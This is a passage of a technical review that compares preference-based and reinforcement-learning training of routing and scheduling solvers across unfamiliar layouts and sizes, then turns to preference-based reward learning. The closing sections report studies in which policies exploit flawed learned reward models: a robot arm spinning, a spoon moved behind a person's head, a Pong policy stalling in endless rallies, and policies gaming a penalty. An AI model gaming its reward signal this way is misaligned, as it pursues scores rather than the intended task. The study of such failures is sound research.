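The CVRP figures are harder to reconcile. The gaps are smaller on four of the five layouts the solver hadn't trained on than on the uniform maps, and the REINFORCE gap is half as large on grid and implosion maps. The problems don't look much easier, since the reference routes for implosion maps average 15.47, close to the 15.56 that Xu and colleagues give for their 100-customer CVRP test set.

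A difference in settings is a likelier explanation, but Pan and colleagues do not state how many starting points or rotated copies the solvers used in the layout test. They may also have given HGS less time, which would lengthen the reference routes and make every gap look smaller. PO's shares would then be too high. For example, if both grid gaps were really 0.9 points larger, PO would have reduced the gap from 1.76% to 1.53%, a 13% reduction instead of 27%.

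The grid figures for the CVRP are also inconsistent. The printed average lengths are 15.79 for REINFORCE, 15.76 for PO and 15.59 for HGS. These put REINFORCE about 1.28% and PO about 1.09% above HGS, but the published gaps are 0.86% and 0.63%. A misprint in the HGS length would explain this, since 15.66 roughly fits both published gaps.

It is also unclear whether the layout test used PO alone or PO followed by fine-tuning on tours improved by local search. The label in the test suggests PO alone. On uniform maps, the fine-tuned version had gaps of 0.03% for the TSP and 1.19% for the CVRP. If that version was the one tested, PO's share on uniform maps would be 80% for the TSP and 32% for the CVRP, higher than on any of the new layouts.

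Pan and colleagues report no repeated training runs or error bars. Each layout has 10,000 test maps, so chance in choosing them matters little, but two runs of the same training method can produce somewhat different solvers. The ten comparisons involve only four trained solvers, so PO's ten wins are not independent of one another.

The choice of POMO as the solver also favoured PO. On the CVRP with 100 uniformly distributed customers, PO cut POMO's gap by 22%, the Attention Model's by 11% and Sym-NCO's by 9%. With only 20 cities or customers, the Attention Model did slightly worse with PO than with REINFORCE on both problems.

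### A solver already built to generalise

Pan and colleagues also applied PO to ELG, the solver with a second policy for the current city's neighbourhood, and tested it on the public TSPLib and CVRPLib collections.

| Test problems | ELG with REINFORCE | ELG with PO | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| TSPLib, up to 200 cities | 1.12 | 1.04 | 7% |
| TSPLib, over 200 cities | 5.90 | 5.84 | 1% |
| TSPLib, all | 3.08 | 3.00 | 3% |
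| CVRPLib, up to 200 customers | 4.51 | 4.39 | 3% |
| CVRPLib, over 200 customers | 6.46 | 6.37 | 1% |
| CVRPLib, all | 6.03 | 5.94 | 1% |

PO improved every figure, but by no more than 0.12 points. Its gain was smallest, in both absolute and relative terms, on the larger problems. These differ most from the training maps and leave the most room for improvement, so the benefit should have been clearest there if comparisons corrected a tendency to overfit. The CVRPLib set contains only 100 problems, and a difference of 0.09 points from one training run could easily be due to chance.

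The gain may be small because ELG's local policy already supplies most of what PO would add, or because PO helps less with a change of size than with a change of layout. Without ELG's gaps on its training distribution, it isn't possible to say whether PO's benefit shrank on unfamiliar problems or was small from the start.

### BOPO on larger maps

BOPO, which compares each solution with the best one in the sample, produced larger improvements. Liao and colleagues trained POMO's network on uniform maps and tested it on TSPLib, using eight rotated or reflected copies of each map. The table gives the gaps in percent.

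| Test maps | POMO with REINFORCE | POMO with BOPO | Improvement in points | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New uniform maps, 100 cities | 0.14 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 71% |
| TSPLib, smallest maps | 2.36 | 1.26 | 1.10 | 47% |
| TSPLib, next group, under 200 cities | 3.08 | 2.55 | 0.53 | 17% |
| TSPLib, 200 to 499 cities | 14.81 | 10.41 | 4.40 | 30% |
| TSPLib, 500 cities or more | 30.14 | 22.44 | 7.70 | 26% |

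BOPO's 7.7-point improvement on the largest maps is far larger than any improvement from PO in the layout test. But BOPO's advantage as a share of the gap was smaller on every TSPLib group than on uniform maps.

The share of the gap that BOPO removed on uniform maps depends heavily on the rotated and reflected copies. Without them, BOPO reduced the gap from 0.46% to 0.37%, a cut of only 20%. Compared with that 20%, BOPO transferred better than expected on three of the four TSPLib groups. The TSPLib tests used the copies, so 71% is the closer comparison, but shares of such small gaps are weak evidence. The safest conclusion is that BOPO made this network noticeably better on large maps, where there was much room for improvement. Even so, a 22% gap is poor in absolute terms. In the survey by Ba and colleagues, random insertion had an average gap of 10.6% on benchmark maps with fewer than 1,000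 cities.

Liao and colleagues point out that BOPO trained for 700 epochs and POMO for 2,000. But BOPO sampled 256 tours per map, while POMO normally samples 100. If their epochs contained the same number of maps, BOPO sampled about 90% as many tours in total as POMO. BOPO's lead also depends on the set-up. When Gu and colleagues retrained both methods, BOPO's gap on uniform 100-city maps was six times REINFORCE's.

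Liao and colleagues also tested BOPO with INViT, a more recent routing network, on uniform, clustered, explosion and implosion maps of several sizes. For a fairer comparison, they retrained the reinforcement-learning version with BOPO's smaller batch size. They report that BOPO was consistently better, but they plot the results without giving the numbers. BOPO also did better on uniform maps, so this test too doesn't show how much of the improvement is specific to unfamiliar layouts.

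### Job shops with more jobs than in training

Scheduling offers a clearer sign of better transfer, but the comparison is with a different method. In job-shop scheduling, a problem's shape is its number of jobs and machines. Liao and colleagues trained a solver on 30,000 problems of six shapes, from 10 jobs on 10 machines to 20 jobs on 20. They tested it on public benchmarks that include shapes with up to 100 jobs, and compared BOPO with SLIM, the self-labelling method, using the same network for both. The table also includes SLIM with its developers' own network. The figures are average gaps in percent, computed here from the published results for each shape, when each solver takes the best of 512 sampled schedules.

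| Benchmark and shapes | SLIM, same network | BOPO | SLIM, original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taillard, shapes in training | 9.2 | 7.9 | 8.1 |
| Taillard, larger shapes | 9.9 | 7.2 | 7.6 |
| Demirkol, shapes in training | 13.4 | 11.1 | 11.8 |
| Demirkol, larger shapes | 17.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |

With the same network, BOPO's gap was 14% smaller than SLIM's on the Taillard shapes used in training and 27% smaller on the larger ones. On the Demirkol benchmark, it was 17% smaller on the training shapes and 23% smaller on the larger ones. BOPO's advantage therefore grew on unfamiliar shapes in both benchmarks, which one would not expect from a general improvement in optimisation.

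The last column weakens the result, because SLIM with its original network closed most of the gap to BOPO and matched it on the larger Demirkol shapes. SLIM's poor transfer was therefore partly due to a network that suited it badly. Another limitation is that the comparison is with self-labelling, not reinforcement learning. BOPO's advantage may come from learning from the worse solutions, which SLIM discards but REINFORCE also uses.

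Results were mixed on the flexible job shop problem, where an operation can run on more than one machine. Liao and colleagues trained BOPO on problems where each operation could run on up to three machines or up to all of them, then tested it on both kinds and on an unseen kind with at most two machines per operation. With greedy decoding, BOPO beat the best reinforcement-learning solver on both training kinds (8.4% against 9.6%, and 1.8% against 3.8%) but lost on the unseen one (14.5% against 13.2%). BOPO won on all three when both solvers took the best of 100 samples. The solvers use different networks, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the training method.

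### A preference loss that may overfit

Learning from comparisons does not guarantee good transfer, as one of the losses in the BOPO experiments suggests. SimPO is a loss from language-model training. If $\bar\ell(y)$ is the average log-probability per step of solution $y$, the loss for a better solution $y_w$ and a worse one $y_l$ is

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar\ell(y_w) - \bar\ell(y_l)] - \gamma\big).$$

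With the margin $\gamma$, the loss becomes small only once the policy favours the better solution by a certain amount. Liao and colleagues used the standard values, $\beta = 2$ and $\gamma = 1$. The table gives average job-shop gaps in percent with 512 samples. The middle column is for BOPO's loss without its cost ratio, which is the formula above with $\beta = 1$ and no margin.

| Benchmark | SimPO | BOPO without the cost ratio | BOPO |
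|---|---|---|---|
| Taillard | 7.7 | 7.6 | 7.5 |
| Lawrence | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.3 |
| Demirkol | 14.1 | 13.2 | 12.9 |

SimPO kept up on two benchmarks but fell behind on Demirkol, whose problems Liao and colleagues say differ most from the training data. They suspect that SimPO's margin, $\gamma$, causes overfitting. This is plausible because the loss keeps pushing the policy towards near-certainty about the training problems. A pair's weight in the update is proportional to $\sigma(\gamma - \beta d)$, where $d$ is the difference in average log-probability between the better schedule and the other. With SimPO's values, this is 0.73 when the policy gives both schedules the same probability, and it falls to 0.5 only at $d = 0.5$. A schedule for 15 jobs on 15 machines has 225 steps, so at that point the better schedule is already about $10^{49}$ times as likely as the other under the policy.

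The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because SimPO also has a larger $\beta$. Unfamiliar shapes alone can't have caused the weak result, since five of the eight Taillard shapes were also absent from training.

### One solver for many routing problems

*Improving Cross-Problem Vehicle Routing with Locally Augmented Preferences and Representation Disentanglement* (Corrêa, Nascimento and Moniz, August 2026) tests preference training on a harder kind of transfer, to routing problems with new constraints. Corrêa and colleagues trained a single solver on 16 versions of the CVRP that combine four optional rules: vehicles need not return to the depot, customers have time windows, routes have a maximum length, and some customers need a pickup after all deliveries on the route. They then tested the solver on 32 further versions that had several depots, allowed pickups and deliveries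 in any order, or both.

As with mixed layouts, training on a mixture of problems favours PO because its labels don't depend on how long typical routes are, which is unrelated to overfitting. With 50 customers, reference solutions average 6.5 in length when vehicles don't have to return and 18.4 in the version with time windows, pickups and a maximum length. REINFORCE therefore gives the longer routes almost three times the weight for the same percentage difference.

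Corrêa and colleagues changed the training method and the encoder of earlier solvers. Their training method, POLAR, adds a local search to PO that improves the best sampled solution before the comparisons in the last 50 of 300 epochs. Each layer of their encoder, PLE, has one block for what all the problems share and three whose influence depends on the active constraints. They tested the two changes separately, and the table combines the average gaps, in percent, from those tests on the 16 training versions with 50 customers.

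| Training method | Ordinary encoder | PLE encoder |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | – | 1.432 |
| PO | 1.441 | 1.282 |
| POLAR | 1.359 | 1.192 |

With the PLE encoder, replacing REINFORCE with PO lowered the gap by 0.15 points, and adding the local search lowered it by another 0.09. Replacing the ordinary encoder with PLE lowered the gap by 0.16 to 0.17 points, about as much as the switch to preferences. PLE has nearly four times as many parameters, but its size doesn't fully explain the improvement, because an ordinary encoder with the same number of blocks still did worse.

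The local search improves the solutions being compared, so its benefit is separate from the benefit of using comparisons. Xu and colleagues found a much larger effect from local search. When they removed it from DPO training, the gap on 1,000-city maps rose from 4.84% to 9.55%.

All these ablations used the same kinds of problems as training. The transfer tests compare the complete solver with earlier ones that differ in both training method and encoder. The next table compares it with RouteFinder, an earlier solver trained by reinforcement learning. Both were trained on problems with 100 customers. The RouteFinder figures for the problem versions used in training and for the CVRPLib set are computed from the published results.

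| Test problems | RouteFinder | POLAR with PLE | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 training versions | 3.13 | 2.10 | 33% |
| 32 new versions | 30.85 | 21.30 | 31% |
| CVRPLib, 100 problems | 8.4 | 5.86 | 31% |

The complete solver removed about a third of RouteFinder's gap in each case. PO showed the same pattern in the layout test, where the improvement was large in percentage points on unfamiliar problems but a similar share of the gap everywhere. Most of the improvement on the new versions came from problems with several depots, where the average gap fell from about 37% to 25%. On the eight new versions with a single depot, the average gap fell from 12.2% to 10.8%, and the two solvers performed nearly equally on the four that had time windows.

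The runner-up on the new versions, FiLMMeD, was also trained with PO and had an average gap of 23.5%. It builds on CaDA, which had a gap of 34.3%, but adds both a new network component and the preference loss, so we can't tell from the ranking which of them helped. Corrêa and colleagues had already trained their own network with REINFORCE for the ablation, and running that solver on the 32 new versions would have directly measured how preferences affect transfer.

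## Selective problems, where preference training transfers worse

In a selective problem, the solver also chooses which places or items to include, whereas a TSP or CVRP solution must visit every place. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, by Haohui Zhang, Xinyu Hu and colleagues, tests PO on four selective problems. Its results are the strongest evidence against the claim that preference training reduces overfitting.

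### Choosing what to include

In the orienteering problem, each place offers a prize. The solver plans one route from a depot and back, and tries to collect the largest total prize without exceeding a length limit. Kool and colleagues set the limit to 4 for 100 places scattered over a square of side 1. That is about half the length of a full tour, so the route can reach roughly half of the places, which is where the number of possible selections is largest. In the hardest version, prizes grow with the distance $d_i$ from the depot:

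$$\rho_i = \frac{1}{100}\left(1 + \left\lfloor 99\,\frac{d_i}{\max_j d_j} \right\rfloor\right).$$

In the prize-collecting TSP, the solver must collect a minimum total prize while minimising the length of the route plus a penalty for each place it skips. In the stochastic version, each place's actual prize becomes known only on arrival. In the knapsack problem, which involves no route, the solver picks the most valuable set of items that stays within a weight limit.

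Suppose ten places near the depot offer 0.2 each, eight places in a far corner offer 0.9 each, and the length limit lets a route visit only one group. A route through the near group collects 2.0, and a route through the far group collects 7.2. In the TSP, both routes would have to visit all 18 places and would differ only in the order.

Haohui Zhang and colleagues assume that sampled solutions therefore differ much more in value on selective problems. Published figures support this for orienteering but not for the knapsack problem. In tests by Kwon and colleagues, a single POMO tour of 100 cities was about 0.5% longer than the best from 100 starting cities. After 20 epochs of one of the new study's short orienteering runs with 100 places, the average route collected 3.7% less than the best. For a knapsack with 200 items, a single POMO solution was worth only 0.4% less than the best of its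 solutions.

Selective problems also undermine POMO's method of building a solution from every starting place, because some places don't belong in any good solution. Haohui Zhang and colleagues instead use the network to pick the most promising first steps and build one solution from each.

### Transfer to larger problems

The solvers were trained on orienteering problems with 100 places and knapsack problems with 200 items, then tested on larger ones without further training. The larger test sets come from *UDC* (2024), which introduced a solver that divides large problems into parts. They contain 128 problems at size 500 and 128 at size 1,000, but only 16 at size 2,000.

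The table gives the percentage shortfall in prize or value compared with Compass (a genetic algorithm for orienteering) or OR-Tools (for the knapsack). A negative figure means the solver collected more than Compass. RWPO is the study's modification of PO that also uses the size of the difference between two solutions.

| Problem and size | POMO | PO | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering, 100 | −0.05 | −0.38 | −0.46 |
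| Orienteering, 500 | 19.77 | 56.04 | 7.70 |
| Orienteering, 1,000 | 31.43 | 64.36 | 13.93 |
| Orienteering, 2,000 | 40.39 | 70.60 | 19.28 |
| Knapsack, 200 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Knapsack, 500 | 0.04 | 15.28 | 1.42 |
| Knapsack, 1,000 | 1.44 | 42.88 | 1.82 |
| Knapsack, 2,000 | 9.02 | 55.60 | 2.92 |

In both problems, PO was slightly better than POMO at the training size but far worse at every larger size. In orienteering, the PO solver made almost no use of the extra places when maps grew from 100 places to 500. Its total prize rose only from 33.3 to 35.7, while Compass's rose from 33.1 to 81.1.

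The orienteering comparison is the more reliable of the two because the researchers trained both POMO and PO in the same set-up. For the knapsack, they used the official pretrained POMO model, so its training differed from PO's in more than the loss. PO's knapsack result is strikingly poor even without that comparison. With 2,000 items and a weight limit of 200, random packing would fit about 400 items, worth about 200 in total. The PO solver reached 230, and the optimum was 518.

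Pan and colleagues' extra training stage, which uses tours improved by local search, made the specialisation worse. It lowered PO's orienteering gap at size 100 from −0.38% to −0.45%, but raised the gap at size 500 from 56.0% to 58.5% and at size 2,000 from 70.6% to 73.3%. PO's better optimisation on its training distribution therefore doesn't guarantee better transfer.

The evidence against PO is less clear in the prize-collecting TSP, where the study has no POMO result. PO's gap was 24% at size 500 and 71% at size 2,000. Sym-NCO did worse (49% and 86%), and MDAM, another solver trained by reinforcement learning, did better (14% and 35%). These solvers differ in more than the training method, so the results don't show whether training on preferences helped or hurt.

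### OPLib

Results on the larger orienteering maps are harder to interpret because the problem becomes more selective as well as larger. The length limit stays at 4, while a full tour averages about 16.5 for 500 places and 32.5 for 2,000. The limit therefore falls from about half of a full tour in training to about a quarter for 500 places and an eighth for 2,000.

OPLib, a public collection of 258 problems, avoids this. According to *A revisited branch-and-cut algorithm for large-scale orienteering problems* (2020), the problems use TSPLIB maps with up to 7,397 places, and each limits the route to half the length of the map's TSP solution. The table gives average percentage gaps for solvers trained on problems with 100 places.

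| Places | POMO | PO | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 to 200 | 6.03 | 13.31 | 6.35 |
| 201 to 400 | 10.98 | 41.47 | 10.77 |
| 401 to 2,000 | 41.04 | 62.79 | 26.71 |
| 2,001 to 5,934 | 61.54 | 75.99 | 35.72 |

PO did worse than POMO in every group. The smallest maps are the most informative because they are close in size to the training maps and differ mainly in layout. On these, PO's gap was more than twice POMO's, although Pan and colleagues had found PO better on every new layout they tried in the TSP and CVRP. RWPO only matched POMO on maps with up to 400 places but outperformed it on larger ones.

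OPLib divides its problems into three "generations" by how they assign prizes. Haohui Zhang and colleagues used only Generation 3, whose prizes most resemble those in training, so that a change in prizes wouldn't confound the effects of size and layout. This makes the results easier to interpret, but they don't show how PO and POMO would respond to different prizes. Equal or random prizes would be a fair test, because the network receives the prizes as input and one policy could be optimal for all of them. Such a test would also be closer to the "different reward functions" in Pan and colleagues' claim than any of their own experiments.

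The tests also leave out the newest part of the benchmark, a fourth generation with varying length limits described in *A survey of the orienteering problem* (2025). Haohui Zhang and colleagues did vary the limit on artificial maps, and found that RWPO beat both POMO and PO in every setting. POMO beat PO in several of the settings with large maps.

### Near-ties and large differences

They attribute this to PO's labels, which are the same for a tiny improvement and a huge one. They illustrate it with two pairs of solutions. In the first pair, the better solution is worth 10 more, and the policy gives it a log-probability 0.01 higher. In the second, the better solution is worth only 0.01 more, but its log-probability is 50 lower.

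PO's weight for a pair is $\sigma(-\alpha m)$, where $m$ is the log-probability of the better solution minus that of the worse one. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the first pair gets a weight of 0.50 and the second gets 0.92. PO therefore gives almost twice as much weight to the second pair, even though its difference in value is a thousandth as large. REINFORCE would give the first pair a weight of 10 and the second 0.01.

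RWPO multiplies each pair's weight by

$$\omega = 1 + \lambda\,\frac{\Delta r}{\bar\Delta + \epsilon},$$

where $\Delta r$ is the difference in reward, $\bar\Delta$ is the average difference in the batch, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The researchers set $\lambda$ to 0.5 for orienteering and the knapsack. If the batch contained only the two pairs in the example, $\omega$ would be 2.0 for the first and 1.0 for the second, and their weights would become 1.00 and 0.93. The first pair now counts for more, but only just, because the constant 1 in the formula leaves a near-tie with all the weight it had in PO.

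A second change has a larger effect in this example. The loss used in the experiments also includes the reverse comparison, with a weight of 1:

$$L = -\,\omega \log \sigma(\alpha m) - \log \sigma(-\alpha m).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $m$ to zero gives the difference in log-probability that minimises the loss:

$$m^* = \frac{1}{\alpha}\log \omega.$$

In the example, $m^*$ is 13.9 for the first pair and 0.02 for the second. The policy should therefore make the better solution in the first pair about a million times as likely as its rival, and keep the two solutions in the second pair almost equally likely. PO has no point at which it stops widening the gap, even when two solutions are nearly tied.

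The transfer results for RWPO therefore have two possible causes, its use of reward differences and the limit on how far its loss separates a pair. Short training runs on 100-place maps suggest that both matter. After 20 epochs with $\lambda = 0.5$ and no correction for solution length, the version without reverse comparisons collected 32.23 and the full version 32.64. Putting more weight on reward differences did not always help. With a moderate length correction, the full version collected 32.29 at $\lambda = 0$, 32.82 at 0.5 and 32.12 at 1.

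The result for $\lambda = 0$ is puzzling because the two terms of the loss are then symmetric and contain no information about which solution is better, so a solver should not be able to learn from the loss. The paper calls this setting the "purely ordinal baseline", and the run may have used ordinary PO.

### How much transfer RWPO restores

RWPO's benefit varied greatly between problems. The table gives the share of PO's gap that it removed, calculated from the published gaps.

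| Problem | Size 500 | Size 1,000 | Size 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orienteering | 86% | 78% | 73% |
| Knapsack | 91% | 96% | 95% |
| Prize-collecting TSP | 12% | 27% | 22% |
| Stochastic prize-collecting TSP | −1% | 29% | 40% |
| CVRP | 20% | 16% | 14% |

The small benefit in the CVRP, where the solver has to serve every customer, fits the explanation that reward differences matter most when solutions vary widely. The prize-collecting results fit it less well, since those problems are selective too. The knapsack result also fits it less well, because RWPO helped most there even though trained POMO solvers produce solutions of nearly equal value. That result may be better explained by RWPO limiting how far training separates such solutions than by it giving large differences more weight.

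### The link to policy gradients

Haohui Zhang and colleagues also prove a result that relates RWPO to REINFORCE. It uses the pairwise form of REINFORCE, which multiplies each pair's difference in gradients, $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_i) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau_j)$, by $\Delta r$, where $\tau_i$ is the better solution. RWPO multiplies the same difference by $\alpha\,\omega\,\sigma(-\alpha m)$. If the length of this difference never exceeds $G$, then

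$$\big\|\nabla J - \nabla L_\omega\big\| \le G\;\mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}(\Delta r > 0)\,\big|\Delta r - \alpha\,\omega\,\sigma(-\alpha m)\big|\Big],$$

where $L_\omega$ is the weighted preference objective to be maximised. The closer the two multipliers, the closer the updates must be.

The proof assumes that the pairs come from the current policy, and it omits the reverse comparisons and length correction used in the experiments. The researchers say that the proof motivates the method but does not establish convergence or a higher expected reward. It also can't explain why RWPO transferred better than POMO in orienteering, because a method that only approximated REINFORCE should transfer about as well as REINFORCE.

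### What happens inside the solvers

The researchers looked for signs of the failure inside the network by measuring two kinds of entropy as the solvers built orienteering routes. The first is the entropy of the policy's distribution over the next place. The second is the entropy of the vectors that the decoder uses to score the next places, each of which summarises the route so far and the remaining length. This entropy is high when the vectors point in many different directions across routes and maps.

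On maps with 500 and 1,000 places, PO's policy entropy stayed high for much of the route, meaning that it spread probability widely over the possible next places. The vectors it used to summarize different situations were also comparatively alike. RWPO had lower entropy early on and more varied vectors over much of the later route.

Another test estimated how much information these vectors contain about the state of the route. At 500 places, PO's vectors contained much less about the prize collected and the remaining length than RWPO's. POMO's vectors also kept much of this information, in some cases about as much as RWPO's, even though POMO's gap was much larger. The measure therefore distinguishes PO from the other two better than it predicts how well a solver transfers. The researchers call the entropy analyses "purely observational" and suggest altering the vectors directly to test whether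 they cause the difference.

### Why the TSP results look different

Pan and colleagues changed the layout of the cities, while most of the new experiments changed the number of places. An appendix with CVRP results helps to separate a change of size from selection:

| Customers | POMO | PO | RWPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| 500 | 19.90 | 17.53 | 14.10 |
| 1,000 | 23.18 | 45.78 | 38.35 |
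| 2,000 | 53.87 | 108.09 | 93.26 |

On the CVRP, PO beat POMO at 500 customers but lost badly at 1,000 and 2,000. The CVRP is not selective, so size alone may be enough to reverse PO's advantage. But this POMO is again an official pretrained model, trained for 30,500 epochs compared with 4,000 for PO. Vehicle capacity also rises with size in these test sets, so each route serves about 60 customers in the 2,000-customer problems, instead of the usual ten in training.

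Larger maps do not seem to put preference training at a disadvantage in the TSP. Liao and colleagues found that BOPO beat REINFORCE on TSPLib maps with 500 cities or more. POMO is not unusually good at orienteering either. In the tests reported in *UDC*, its TSP gap was 22% at 500 cities and 57% at 2,000, compared with 20% and 40% for orienteering here. PO did unusually badly at orienteering, and its results were poor even on the smallest OPLib maps. This suggests that the kind of problem is at least part of the reason for PO's poor results.

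Every tour of 100 cities has the same number of steps, but the number varies between orienteering routes. If a solver gives each step a probability of 0.9, a route with 50 visits is about a third as likely as one with 40. This puts longer routes at a disadvantage, although they often collect more. To reduce this disadvantage, Haohui Zhang and colleagues multiply each log-probability by $T^{-\beta}$, where $T$ is the number of steps and $\beta$ is 0.3 for orienteering.

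This is unlikely to explain PO's failure. With $\alpha = 0.05$, the difference between 40 and 50 visits changes a pair's weight in PO only from 0.50 to 0.51. The paper also lists the same $\beta$ for all three training methods, which suggests PO had the correction too. In the short runs, the correction helped RWPO on maps with 100 places and slightly harmed it on maps with 50.

Tuning is a more serious concern. Pan and colleagues tuned PO's $\alpha$ for each problem, but the researchers reused the value Pan and colleagues had chosen for POMO on the TSP. They also used the Bradley–Terry version of PO for orienteering and the knapsack, although the exponential version had worked better on larger or harder problems. For RWPO, they tried several values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ on orienteering itself.

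PO seems not to have trained well even on maps of the training size. During training, its best route on each 100-place map was about as good as RWPO's, but its average over all starting choices kept fluctuating. Reporting only the best route hides this at the training size. A better-tuned PO might be steadier and lose less on larger maps, and orienteering runs with several values of $\alpha$ would show how much tuning helps. The study also has no TSP results, so it can't show whether the same version of PO would still beat POMO on TSP, or whether it would fail on large maps whatever the problem.

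## Preferences given by people: learned rewards and language models

Unlike route planning, many tasks have no reward that a program can compute, so the training signal has to come from people's judgements. Pan and colleagues' point about not needing true rewards applies best to these tasks. But here preference training adds a second network that can overfit, the reward model, which has to generalise from people's choices about a small sample of behaviour to all other behaviour.

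### Where each step can fail

One of the tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) is a simulated robot that feeds a person with a spoon. Suppose, to simplify, that only the spoon's final position matters. Let $y$ be its distance in front of the mouth in centimetres, with negative values behind it, so that the true reward is $-|y|$. Training can go wrong at each step:

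- Someone collects movements for people to compare. Nearly all successful movements approach the mouth from the front, so the comparisons contain no information about positions behind it.
- People label the pairs. They sometimes make mistakes, and they may judge by something the reward model cannot observe, such as food falling off the spoon.
- A program fits the reward model. The functions $-|y|$ and $-y$ rank all movements that end in front of the mouth in the same order, so the model can fit every comparison perfectly with either one.
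- The policy trains on the model's scores. If the model has learned $-y$, moving the spoon 20 cm behind the mouth scores 20, although the true reward is −20. The policy therefore heads for the region where the model is wrong.
- The finished policy meets a new task. It no longer uses the reward model, so it can specialise like any other policy. If it trains further on the new task, the reward model has to be right there as well.

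Even if the robot, the person and the task stay the same, the fourth step creates a distribution shift during training, because the policy comes to produce behaviour that differs from the behaviour people compared.

Replacing the comparisons with numerical scores would not have helped in this example. For movements that end in front of the mouth, $-y$ and $-|y|$ are equal, so exact scores would fit both functions too. The ambiguity comes from the choice of movements. PO avoids it by labelling new tours throughout training.

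### Learned rewards that beat the true reward

Learned rewards can nonetheless work very well on the task they were made for. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained policies without access to the true reward. While a policy acted in the environment, people compared pairs of video clips one or two seconds long, and a program kept refitting a reward model to their choices.

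On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained with 700 human comparisons per task nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 artificial labels, which a program computed from the true reward, the policies did slightly better on average than those trained on the true reward.

The labels contained no information beyond the true reward, so the advantage must have come from how the reward model represented that reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it assigned positive rewards to behaviour that usually comes before a high reward, so the policy received useful feedback earlier.

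Human labellers can add reward shaping through their preferences. In the driving game Enduro, a policy early in training seldom overtakes another car by chance, so it seldom scores. The labellers favoured any progress towards overtaking, and the policy trained on their preferences outperformed a standard method trained on the game's score. In a task with a four-legged robot, training on human labels worked better than training on artificial ones, apparently because the instructions asked people to prefer clips in which the robot stood upright.

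Results varied more in other Atari games. Training on artificial labels came close to training on the true reward in Pong and BeamRider but never matched it in Breakout or Space Invaders. With human labels, the policy for Q*bert failed to get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

Christiano and colleagues tested the effect of using comparisons by fitting the reward model either to comparisons of clips or to the clips' true total rewards. Comparisons worked much better in the robotics tasks, probably because the rewards varied widely in size and were hard to predict. In Atari, where the researchers had reduced rewards to little more than their sign, neither kind of label was consistently better. This resembles the case for PO, since comparisons help when the scale of the reward makes learning difficult. However, all these policies were tested on the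 task they had trained on, so the experiment provides no evidence about transfer.

Another experiment used only comparisons from the start of training. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and some policies behaved strangely. In Pong, one learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. The policy had reached situations that the early clips did not cover.

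*Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that collecting labels throughout training is not enough if they concern the wrong behaviour. Many methods collect labels on the clips about which several reward models disagree most. In a simple navigation task, these clips mostly showed places that the current policy no longer visited, so labelling them improved the reward model without helping the policy much. Choosing clips from the policy's recent behaviour worked considerably better. Performance on walking and running tasks declined when 20% or 50% of the clips came from the whole training history instead.

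This remedy may make the reward model harder to reuse after the task changes, because a model fitted mainly to the current policy's behaviour is less likely to be accurate elsewhere. The gains that Hu and colleagues report are in how quickly a policy learns its task and how few labels it needs.

### Accurate reward models that mislead the policy

Tien and colleagues tested how well a reward model's accuracy on comparisons predicts the success of a policy trained on it. They generated 52,326 error-free comparisons for each of three simulated robot tasks, fitted a reward model, and trained one policy on that model and another on the true reward. The table gives the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons and the policies' success rates, in percent. The last two columns give the reward model's scores for the two policies.

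| Task | Accuracy on new comparisons | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward | Model's score, learned-reward policy | Model's score, true-reward policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6 | 10.0 | 82.7 | 45.0 | 3.4 |
| Feeding | 97.6 | 60.3 | 99.0 | 277.2 | 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8 | 1.3 | 97.0 | 16.6 | 10.3 |

All three reward models predicted new comparisons well, but the policies trained on them did much worse than those trained on the true reward. The reward models gave high scores to bad behaviour. Each policy scored higher on its reward model than the successful policy did, so weak policy training can't explain the failure.

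In the reaching task, the robot folded its arm and spun. High speeds were slightly more common in the better training movements, and the spinning arm reached speeds far beyond any in the comparisons. In the feeding task, the model had learned the signed distance to the mouth instead of the absolute distance, as in the simplified example above. The robot moved the spoon towards the person's head and even behind it.

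The number of comparisons, 52,326, overstates the variety of the data. It is exactly how many pairs 324 recordings can form, so the comparisons probably came from only 324 movements, which the researchers made by adding random actions to an expert policy. The new comparisons came from other recordings made in the same way, so they did not reveal the problem. In the terms used for policies, the reward model had specialised in the kind of movement its comparisons showed. It had not memorised the comparisons, since it did equally well on new ones.

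Further experiments changed one condition at a time:

- Removing irrelevant inputs, such as joint speeds, greatly improved the reaching policy but did not help in the feeding task, where the misleading input was the distance itself.
- Noisy labels made policies much worse while accuracy stayed high. Some models with 99.5% accuracy on held-out comparisons led to worse policies than models with 98.5% that had trained on less data.
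- When the reward model could not observe the food on the spoon, the feeding policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%. A policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time without observing the food.
- Larger reward models did not reliably help. Nor did penalising the policy for leaving the behaviour in the comparisons, because the policy found ways to exploit the penalty too.

Label noise and missing inputs therefore make the problem worse, but it also occurred in the main experiment, which had perfect labels and all the relevant inputs. This experiment doesn't show that comparisons are worse than numerical labels, since the researchers did not fit reward models to scores for the same movements.

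*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls a reward model's reliance on misleading correlations "reward confusion". It compares this to goal misgeneralisation in CoinRun, where the policy learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct. A policy trained on a learned reward can fail in the same way even if the reward model is perfect. It can also fail because the reward model relied on a misleading correlation.

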